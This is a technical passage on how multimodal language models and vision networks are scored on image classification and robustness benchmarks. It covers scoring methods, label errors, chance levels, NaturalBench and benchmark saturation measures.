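Likelihood scoring ignores what the model would write. Researchers calculate how probable the model finds each class name as an answer, and take the most probable one. The difficulty is that names differ in length and in how common they are. Adding up the log-probabilities of a name's tokens favours short names, while averaging them favours long names whose later tokens are easy to guess, as "terrier" is after "Norfolk". Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* On ImageNet, a model called BLIP-2 scored 21.0% with the sum and 5.1% with the average. They also tried a correction for common names:

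score(c) = t · P(c | image, prompt) + (1 − t) · P(c | prompt)

When t is above 1, the second term subtracts the preference the model would have for the name c without the picture. With averaging, this raised BLIP-2's accuracy to 38.7%. Likelihood scoring is slow because it needs a separate calculation for every name, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Researchers can also let the model answer freely and then look for the class name closest in meaning. A text network turns the answer and all the class names into vectors, and the nearest name counts as the prediction. The measured accuracy depends on the text network. Kisel compared three networks, each with and without sentence templates around the class names, and Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%. For each model, the main results use the network that gave the highest score on the same images, which probably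 overstates accuracy slightly.

A crude way to grade an answer is to check whether it contains the class name. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* that this marks "sofa" wrong when the label is "couch", but accepts "trash can" when the label is "can". They therefore also had a second language model, a small version of Llama 3.2, judge whether each answer fitted the label. Such a grader can accept synonyms, but it may be too lenient, as when theirs accepted "food" for a caprese salad.

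### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose a model looks at a Norfolk terrier and recognises only that it is a dog. If nothing stops it, it answers "a dog".

| Method | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 names in the prompt | "A dog" is not on the list | Unscorable, usually counted as wrong |
| Four options: Norfolk terrier, bus, banana, teapot | The model picks the only dog | Right |
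| Four options, all terriers | The model guesses | Right one time in four |
| Likelihood of each name | The model's most probable class name wins | Depends on which breed the model favours |
| Answer must contain the class name | "A dog" does not contain "Norfolk terrier" | Wrong |
| Nearest name by text similarity | The nearest name might be "Eskimo dog" | Probably wrong |
| Another model as grader | A Norfolk terrier is a dog | Right or wrong, depending on how strict the grader is |

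The difference can be as large over a whole dataset. Conti and colleagues asked a version of LLaVA-OneVision what was in pictures of cars and aircraft labelled with the exact vehicle model. It scored 0.0% when the answer had to contain the label and 76.7% with the Llama grader. Neither figure reliably shows how well it can tell one car from another.

### Chance level and the choice of wrong options

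With k options, guessing scores 1/k, which is 50% for two options, 25% for four and 0.1% for 1,000. If a model knows the answer for a share s of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/k

A model that knows 40% of the answers would score 70% with two options, 55% with four and 40% with 1,000.

Partial knowledge raises multiple-choice scores more than blind guessing does. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. A model that can recognise a dog but knows nothing about breeds will answer correctly whenever the wrong options include no other dog, which happens about 68% of the time when three are chosen at random. Including correct guesses in the remaining cases, its expected accuracy on dogs is about 84%. This would fall to 25% if all three wrong options were other breeds, and to less than 1% if the model had to choose from all 1,000 names.

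Kisel measured this effect on 625 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. The table shows accuracy against the original labels, in per cent.

| Wrong options | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Three with similar names | 95.9 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| Three that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label | 90.7 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
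| All 999 other classes | 74.7 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 42.6 |

The four models score almost the same with random options, but GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points on the full list. Wrong options chosen for their similar names make a weaker test than those drawn from real confusions, because objects with similar names can be very different. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "bottle cap".

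The scores in the top row are also higher than ImageNet's labels should allow, since about one in eight is wrong. Multiple choice hides these errors because a wrong label can still be the closest option. If a photograph of a tiger is labelled "tiger cat" and the other options are a bus, a banana and a teapot, a model that recognises the tiger will still choose "tiger cat".

### Why the models trailed their own image networks

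Zhang and colleagues tested ten multimodal language models on ImageNet, and all scored well below CLIP-style models. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 60.6% with all the class names in its prompt, compared with 74.8% for a CLIP ViT-L/14. Most of the open models could not fit the full list in a prompt, and the best of them scored 32.3% when answering in its own words. The LLaVA models did badly even though they process images with the same CLIP network.

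The researchers tested possible causes of the gap mainly on LLaVA-1.5. Rewording the prompt changed its ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points at most. Cutting the number of options from 100 to two narrowed its gap with CLIP from 46 points to 6, though LLaVA-1.5 still made about 24 times as many errors. Likelihood scoring with the correction for common names raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 47.6%. The scoring method accounts for a good part of the gap, but CLIP was still 27 points ahead.

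LLaVA retained most of the information needed for classification. A linear classifier trained on its last-layer features reached 77.1%, compared with 85.2% for one trained on CLIP's features. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA to write ImageNet's class names, and it reached 85.7% when they adjusted only the small network that connects the image network to the language model.

"Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?" concluded that LLaVA had seen too little data linking pictures to class names. LLaVA scored 82.7% on ImageNet classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but 3.0% on those whose names appeared fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy did not vary with these counts, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognize.

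Scoring may also explain some of this pattern. Rare names tend to be specific ones, such as dog breeds, and a model that answers "dog" gets no credit when the answer has to contain the breed. But the fine-tuning results support the data explanation. The correlation with name frequency disappeared after LLaVA trained on ImageNet. On other datasets, training on captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as training on bare labels. On 102 kinds of flower, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 92.0% with captions and to 97.6% with labels.

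Better classification also helped LLaVA answer questions about the objects in images. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet's classes without naming the object, such as where the animal in the picture (a guinea pig) comes from. They filtered the questions and paired them with ImageNet photographs to make a 2,000-question test. Adding ImageNet to LLaVA's usual training data raised its score by 11.8 points, to 49.8%. Training on ImageNet alone lowered it to 30.6%, so the model had lost some of its ability to answer questions.

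Newer multimodal language models still trail their image networks, but by less than earlier models did. Qwen3-VL's image network comes from SigLIP 2. In Kisel's tests on ImageNet's original labels, the matching SigLIP 2 model scored 83.3% and Qwen3-VL scored 68.7%.

### Free answers and the right level of detail

Conti and colleagues asked 13 open models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets, without giving them a list of labels. The datasets, which do not include ImageNet, cover everyday objects, places, textures, actions, satellite images, food, flowers, pets, cars and aircraft. On everyday objects and places, the grader accepted 78.7% of the best model's answers, though only 46.4% of its answers contained the label. CLIP scored 76.4% when choosing from the list, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the grader accepts generic answers, while CLIP had to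 pick the exact class.

The researchers separated vague answers from mistaken ones by combining the grader's verdict with a measure of how similar the answer was to the label. For a picture of a pug, "dog" is correct but generic, and "Pomeranian" is specific but wrong. The similarity cut-off was arbitrary, so the exact share of answers in each category means little, but comparing prompts is still informative. Asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of "What type of object" made answers more specific without making them less accurate. Telling the models to "be specific" increased errors. Asking them to reason before answering helped with similar-looking objects and raised the share of correct and specific answers by up to 13 percentage points for the Qwen2-VL models.

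Some of the answers counted as completely wrong named a different object in the picture. Conti and colleagues ran an automatic tagging program on the images, and 30% to 60% of the completely wrong answers, depending on the model, matched one of its tags. This is a rough estimate because the tagger makes mistakes.

Including example pictures in the prompt can also help. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers* that models do poorly on open-ended answers when the information accompanying the examples is imperfect. Their method, CIRCLE, assigns provisional labels to the examples and repeatedly revises them without further training. They report that it beats CLIP-style models at open-world classification. Scores obtained with example pictures are not comparable with those from a model given only the test picture.

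### ImageNet with corrected labels and better prompts

Kisel also compared answer formats on 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes that exclude most wild animals. The first three columns of the table use the original labels, and the last column uses corrected labels and each language model's best format. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Names in prompt | Names in prompt, answers off the list mapped to the nearest name | Free answer, mapped to the nearest name | Corrected labels |
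|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 | 70.6 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1 | – | – | 87.1 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | – | – | 90.0 |

The question format changes the models' ranking. InternVL3.5 is 21 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision when the prompt lists the class names, but 3 points behind when the models answer freely. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2.

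Correcting the labels reduces EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel concludes that bad labels and flawed evaluation cause much of the apparent weakness of multimodal language models. This conclusion seems right about the size of the gap, but the corrected scoring is generous. It accepts any class in the picture and counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of photographs that show no ImageNet class. EVA-02 had less to gain from the second rule because it already matched many of those photographs' wrong labels.

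After an expert relabelled 159 photographs of weasels and their relatives, GPT-4o's score on them rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%, which put GPT-4o ahead by about six pictures. SigLIP 2 did better than both, at 91.8%.

Small details of the prompt also affect accuracy. Asking for a class number instead of a name cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7%, and sending ten pictures per request instead of one cut it to 27.2%. When all ten pictures came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give every picture in a batch the same label. Testers can easily create such batches by accident, since people often store ImageNet with one folder per class.

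Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Volkov and colleagues report 77.6% for GPT-5.4 with corrected labels, nearly 5 points below Kisel's figure for the older GPT-4o. But they tested all 1,000 classes, including the wild animals, and excluded photographs with no ImageNet class instead of counting them as correct.

### Robustness sets turned into questions

Another approach replaces the class list with questions. Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) did this for two existing image collections in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* Their OODCV-VQA dataset uses OOD-CV's photographs of objects with unusual poses, shapes or textures, or in unusual settings or weather. A program used templates to write questions asking whether an object was in the picture or how many there were.

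All the models except MiniGPT-4 scored above 95% on the yes/no questions, and Tu and colleagues concluded that such models cope well with unusual images. However, these scores are almost no evidence that the models recognised anything, because the correct answer to every question is "yes" and a model that always says yes would score 100%. PandaGPT did score 100%, but it scored 2% when the researchers added a clause that changed the correct answers to "no", such as "once the car has been removed from the scene".

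The counting questions are better, but their answers are still unevenly distributed. Always answering "zero" would score 31.6%, and five models scored between 30% and 33%. The best open model scored 65.6%. Counting is a different skill from naming. The main results also combine ordinary and unusual photographs, so they cannot show whether an odd texture or bad weather lowers accuracy.

Sketchy-VQA pairs each of 2,000 simple line drawings of 50 common objects with two yes/no questions. A second version uses 50 objects with rarer names. Tu and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of true yes cases it finds. The best score was below 70%, and scores were an average of 4.4 points lower on the second version. If half of the correct answers are "yes", always answering yes would give an F1 of 67%, so these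 models may have recognised very little.

*VHELM* (2024), which compares multimodal language models across 21 existing datasets, includes Tu and colleagues' questions in its robustness tests. It rewrites them as multiple choice and accepts only an exact match with the expected letter. Open models did much worse than commercial ones overall, and *VHELM* suggests that they could not follow even simple instructions, which would mean they lost some points for reasons unrelated to vision.

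Other robustness sets use different answer formats. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6% on rotated objects when choosing between two names, and 50.2% on LAION-C when choosing among 16. Solving the guessing formula for s gives 93% and 47%. This corrects for the different chance levels, but not for differences in how plausible the wrong options were.

### NaturalBench and paired questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses no class labels. Each test item has two similar photographs and two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the photographs. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both, so it can answer each question correctly for only one of them.

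The builders started with captioned photographs and looked for pairs in which CLIP-style models and BLIP-2 matched a picture to the wrong caption. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions that should have opposite answers for the two pictures. Two people answered each question from the picture, with "unanswerable" as an option, and the builders kept it only if both agreed on the right answer. The English part has 1,900 items, or 7,600 picture-question combinations.

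The main measure is group accuracy, the share of items for which a model gets all four combinations right. Random guessing scores (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, and always answering "yes" scores zero. The last column gives each model's ordinary accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is what its group accuracy would be if its errors were independent.

| | Accuracy (%) | Group accuracy (%) | Expected if errors were independent (%) |
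|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9 | 14.8 | 22.5 |

Group accuracy makes the gap between models and people look larger. OpenAI's o3 trails people by 37 points on group accuracy but by 11 on single questions. LLaVA-1.5's group accuracy is well below what would be expected if its answers were independent, which fits the benchmark builders' finding that many models tend to repeat an answer whatever the image shows. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the actual and expected figures nearly match, so this tendency seems to matter less for them. Both models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

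To estimate how much this bias lowers scores, the builders adjusted each model's threshold for saying yes, separately for each item, so that it gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Some of that gain comes from forcing an even split, which leaves only six possible arrangements of answers, so guessing would score 17%. This adjustment isn't possible when a user asks a single question.

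The pairing prevents a model from doing well without seeing the images. *NaturalBench*'s builders fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on only the questions and answers from six older benchmarks, and it scored well above chance on held-out questions. After the same training on *NaturalBench*, it scored no better than chance.

The set still has a selection effect, because its image pairs are ones that a CLIP model and similar networks confused, and many of the models tested contain a CLIP image network. The effect is less direct than in ImageNet-D, where the surrogate models had to fail on the final images, because these pairs were selected before anyone wrote the questions. People scored 92.1%, which shows that few questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers, a clear advantage over ImageNet-Hard.

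Scores on this benchmark are hard to compare with scores on the others. Many of the questions concern relations between things, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction, so a low score may not mean that a model failed to recognise an object. The benchmark has no classes to match with ImageNet's, so researchers cannot calculate a drop from ImageNet or effective robustness. They cannot use it to test an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and they can test CLIP-style models only on matching the original photographs with their captions, which is difficult even for recent SigLIP models.

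## How quickly the new benchmarks saturate

A rise of 20 points means more on a benchmark where models had 25 points left to gain than on one where they had 70. The share of headroom closed takes this into account:

share closed = (current best − best at release) / (label ceiling − best at release)

Suppose the best score rises from 30% to 75% on a benchmark with a label ceiling of 90%. Models have then closed 45 of the 60 available points, or three quarters of the headroom. That share depends on the ceiling, since the same rise would close nine tenths of the headroom under a ceiling of 80% and less than two thirds if the labels were perfect.

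### Scores since release

The table compares early scores, in per cent, with the latest ones found. For the three older sets, the early score comes from ResNet-101, a standard classifier at the time, so some models probably did better at release. A dash means that a comparable later score is missing, not that current models would do badly.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Latest score found | Time between | Headroom closed |
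|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 4.5 (ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet) | 92.6 (Perception Encoder, zero-shot, April 2025) | about 6 years | 97% |
| ObjectNet (overlap) | 2019 | 36.6 (ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet) | 88.2 (Perception Encoder, zero-shot, April 2025) | about 5 years | 84% |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 39.8 (ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet) | 96.6 (SigLIP 2, zero-shot, April 2025) | about 5 years | 97% |
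| OOD-CV | November 2021 | 74.2 (ResNet-50, trained on the benchmark's own photographs) | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-Hard | April 2023 | 39.0 (EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet) | 42.2 (best of 103 models, 2026) | about 3 years | 13–19% |
| ImageNet-D | March 2024 | 22.0 (CLIP ResNet-101, zero-shot) | 41.9 (AIMv2, zero-shot, 2025) | about 1 year | ceiling unknown |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon group | 2024 | 83.7 (CLIP ViT-H/14, zero-shot) | – | – | – |
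| LAION-C | June 2025 | 67.5 (EVA giant, trained on ImageNet) | – | – | – |

The last column uses ceilings of 95% for ImageNet-A, 97.7% for ObjectNet and 98.5% for ImageNet-R, based on the low end of the estimates of wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard's ceiling is 56% to 64%. The choice of early score makes little difference for the older sets. For example, using the 28.2% that DeiT-base later reached on ImageNet-A would change the share of the gap closed from 97% to 96%.

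Most of the progress on the older sets came soon after their release.

| Headroom closed (%) | CLIP, 2021 | CoCa, 2022 | Best in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 84 | 97 | 97 |
| ImageNet-A | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| ObjectNet | 58 | 75 | 84 |

ImageNet-R was a hard test for only about a year, and scores have hardly moved since 2022. ObjectNet has lasted longest.

The 2025 records still seem to stand. In September 2026, Huang, Hu and colleagues compared image networks of 0.3 to 0.42 billion parameters in *IronViT*, and two models from 2025 still led. The middle-sized Perception Encoder scored 90.2% on ImageNet-A, and a version of SigLIP 2 scored 95.8% on ImageNet-R. IronViT itself scored 82.0% and 94.1%, but its developers wanted a network that would also work for robots and multimodal language models, rather than one that set records. The five models with zero-shot results were within 2.3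 points of each other on ImageNet-R but spread over 10 points on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A can still separate models of this size, even though the largest ones have nearly saturated it.

Scores on ImageNet-Hard have risen much more slowly, by about 3 points in three years. Wrong labels make much of the remaining gap to 100% impossible to close.

CounterAnimal had little room for improvement even at release. At least 2.2% of its labels are probably wrong, so the best CLIP model at the time could gain at most about 14 points on the uncommon backgrounds. Researchers still use the photographs, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* re-examined the CLIP models from the original paper, and *SwordBench* uses the uncommon group to test methods for steering image representations.

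Later OOD-CV scores come from a different kind of test. In 2024, MetaCLIP scored 58.9% on the photographs of unusual poses, compared with 73.8% for Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 three years earlier. The ResNet-50 had trained on OOD-CV's ten categories, while MetaCLIP was tested zero-shot, so its lower score is not evidence that models got worse.

### Why a score rises

A benchmark score can rise because models recognise objects better, because their training data now include the benchmark's images or images in the same style, or because researchers changed the test. Only the first is progress in vision, and published scores rarely show how much of a rise comes from better recognition.

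The best evidence of better recognition comes from experiments that keep the training data fixed. Bolya and colleagues used the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs but made four changes to CLIP's training: larger batches, a different optimiser, a new way of encoding positions in the image, and a new way of combining the network's outputs. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet and by an average of 3.6 points across six test sets, including ImageNet. Because the training images were the same, the gains can't have come from seeing more sketches or odd photographs.

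Higher resolution also helps on some sets. EVA-CLIP-18B scored 1.6 points higher on ImageNet-A and 1.4 points higher on ObjectNet with 336-pixel input than with 224-pixel input, but its scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-R barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are hard partly because of framing and clutter.

Data quality can matter more than quantity. Huang and colleagues trained the same network on successively smaller selections from a pool of 85 million images, removing near-duplicates and then balancing the subjects. Training on the final 40 million images gave slightly better results than training on the full pool on ImageNet-R (88.0% versus 87.0%) and ImageNet-V2 (78.1% versus 77.4%). On ImageNet-A the two were level, and an intermediate selection of 64 million images scored about a point higher. But the network learned by imitating larger models,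 including Perception Encoder, which had already trained on billions of images, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much data a model needs when it learns from scratch.

Training on images that resemble the benchmark can raise scores much faster. *LAION-C* reports that fine-tuning a CLIP-based classifier on pictures with the benchmark's six distortions raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%, well above the best score of any model without such training. On ImageNet-D, training on easy pictures from the same generator raised a ResNet-18's score by 19 points. AIMv2's 2025 score is 20 points higher than the best CLIP score Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with generated pictures, since recent web data probably contain many of them. A small part seems to come from differences between the two tests.

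Changing the test can shift scores enough to look like several years of progress or decline. The next table shows the largest Perception Encoder's zero-shot scores, from its developers, and its linear-probe scores, from *DINOv3*.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 88.2 |
| Linear probe trained on ImageNet | 89.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.2 |

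The probe is better on ImageNet and worse on everything else. Its ObjectNet score is 8 points below the zero-shot score from the same image network, so recording the probe's score first and the zero-shot score later would show a gain even though the network hadn't changed. Different lists of possible answers may explain some of that difference. Part of the 50-point gap between MiniGPT-4 and CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-D also comes from the test method, because MiniGPT-4 chose between only two answers.

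Researchers can also adjust a trained network at test time. The *ImageNet-Hard* paper tests a method that briefly retrains a network on 16 random crops of each test picture, so that its predictions for the crops agree and become more confident. This raised one ResNet-50's accuracy from 8.0% to 13.6% on ImageNet-A and from 38.6% to 41.4% on ObjectNet.

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) notes that evaluators of zero-shot models normally use class names that OpenAI wrote for CLIP, because they give higher accuracy than ImageNet's own. The same paper tested newer image-text models on ImageNet photographs with cleaner labels, and their scores rose from 83–85% to 91–93% but stayed as close together as before. Better labels can raise the highest possible score without making it easier to tell the leading models apart.

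### Whether the new sets change the ranking

A new benchmark that measures something older ones miss should rank some models differently. LAION-C's ranking has a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with ImageNet-C's, calculated only for models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. This restriction probably lowered the correlation, because models of similar quality change order more easily.

LAION-C agrees more closely with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The main results list both scores for 16 vision models, and the two benchmarks rank 110 of the 118 untied pairs in the same order. Among the ten models above 85% on ImageNet, they agree on 38 of the 44 untied pairs. LAION-C separates these ten models more clearly, since their scores span 31 points on it and only 5 on ImageNet.

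The LAION-C paper reports that scores on its benchmark have a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine models, compared with about 10 on other robustness sets. This seems to overstate LAION-C's advantage. The overall scores of the four LAION-pretrained models in the main results have a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so the larger figure probably includes the differences between mild and severe distortions.

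ImageNet-D gives a less useful ranking. Zhang and colleagues' main results cover ten models that are not multimodal language models, of which three are versions of CLIP and seven are ordinary classifiers. ImageNet-D and ObjectNet rank 36 of the 45 pairs of these models in the same order, including all 21 that compare a CLIP model with an ordinary classifier. They agree on only 15 of the 24 pairs in which both models are of the same kind. The three CLIP models score between 43% and 55% on ObjectNet but between 21.6% and 22.0% on ImageNet-D. Three of the four surrogate models used to select the pictures were also CLIP models, so the selection may have removed most of the pictures that would have separated the CLIP models in the results.

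On ImageNet-Hard, the model whose rank changes most is CLIP, the surrogate used to select the images. The other five networks from the zoom study rank in the same order as on ImageNet, except for two that tie on ImageNet. A changed ranking is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark tests a new skill, unless its builders can show that selection did not cause the change.

### How fast language benchmarks saturate

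In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott and colleagues (2022) analysed saturation across 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing, but the study predates ImageNet-Hard and the later image sets. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and proposed a numerical measure of saturation. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models' scores are too close to tell apart but well below the highest score that seems possible. The three CLIP models' scores on ImageNet-D are a small example of stagnation.

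Their saturation index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

SE estimates how far chance could separate two scores on a test with n questions. An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of the usual n so that very large test sets do not dominate the results.

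By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Many text benchmarks therefore seem to saturate within two years, about as quickly as ImageNet-R did. But the study measured saturation at only one point in time, so it can't show how long any one benchmark took to saturate. It also draws largely on benchmarks that appeared in at least five developers' reports, while few developers report scores on sets like ImageNet-D.

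The same formula gives an index of about 0.83 for ImageNet-R, 0.51 for ImageNet-A and 0.43 for ObjectNet, using the five best scores in Bolya and colleagues' comparison and leaving out an intermediate version of Perception Encoder. For the vision models in LAION-C's main results, the index is below 0.01.

These numbers depend heavily on the square root, which treats ImageNet-R's 30,000 pictures as if there were only 173. With all 30,000, the 0.9 points between first and fifth place would be nearly six times SE, and the index would be close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that using n instead of √n changed the order of their benchmarks little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one.

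It also can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one where progress has stalled, because it treats the best score so far as the highest possible score. It therefore counts a benchmark as nearly saturated whenever the top models score close together, even at 22%. Measuring the share of headroom closed avoids this problem but requires someone to check the labels.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and test set size are the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size is partly built into their index, since a larger test set lowers the standard error and therefore the index. Larger test sets do help distinguish between models, though. LAION-C has 273 images per class so that a 3-point difference between two models would be statistically significant.

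### Private tests, new editions and graded difficulty

Keeping a test set private prevents developers from training on it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Models have used up most of the headroom on ObjectNet. Its photographs are public, but its licence and the lack of near-copies in LAION-400M make leaks an unlikely explanation for high scores. Secrecy cannot stop a benchmark from saturating if models get better at the task, but it can make the improvement easier to believe by making leaked answers a less likely explanation.

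Another proposal is to replace the images regularly. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this and mention Dynabench, a platform that keeps collecting new examples, but they did not measure whether new editions delay saturation. The viewpoint searches described earlier come closest to testing this on images. A new search still found failures in a classifier trained on adversarial viewpoints, though far fewer than in an ordinary classifier, so new editions can probably keep exposing some failures as models improve.

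Scores from different editions of a benchmark are hard to compare, because each edition is made of pictures that misled a different model, called the surrogate. A fall from 60% to 30% could be due entirely to a stronger surrogate. With a stronger surrogate, a larger share of the selected pictures also have wrong labels, so people need to check the labels in each new edition. Builders could make scores comparable by testing the same older models on every edition and by publishing an unselected sample of pictures each time.

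Some replacement benchmarks change the task instead of updating it. *Concept Regions Matter* argues that CounterAnimal is not enough to explain CLIP's errors and introduces COVAR, which generates pictures of each object with different backgrounds, viewpoints and sizes. The paper tests 18 versions of CLIP on it. COVAR may diagnose the errors better, but its scores can't be compared with CounterAnimal's to show how much models have improved.

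Graded difficulty has the best evidence so far. When the easy levels saturate, researchers can still compare models on the hard ones. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier that LAION-C's builders later fine-tuned. It leaves out shapes and stickers because the paper's level-by-level figures for them conflict with its averages.

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5 after fine-tuning |
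|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 99.7 | 95.1 | 56.6 | 92.5 |
| Glitched | 95.9 | 63.6 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 50.8 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Mosaic | 89.0 | 35.8 | 14.7 | 47.7 |

Models had already solved the mildest checkerboard when the benchmark came out, but they still had plenty of room to improve on the strongest. The overall average hides this difference, so a model could improve on the strongest checkerboard without raising that average much.

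The fine-tuned scores also give a rough upper limit on accuracy at each level. Before fine-tuning, the classifier did almost equally badly on the strongest vertical lines and the strongest mosaics. After fine-tuning, it recognised 90% of the images with vertical lines but only 48% of the mosaics, so the mosaics probably contain much less usable information. The limit is only rough because OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, without this training, scored 98.6% on the checkerboard as a whole, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

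Graded difficulty levels help only if the top level is hard enough. On CNS-Bench, DINOv2 lost only 6 points even at the highest shift strength. Dünkel and colleagues could make the shifts stronger, but they already had to discard many images in which the shift had made the object disappear.
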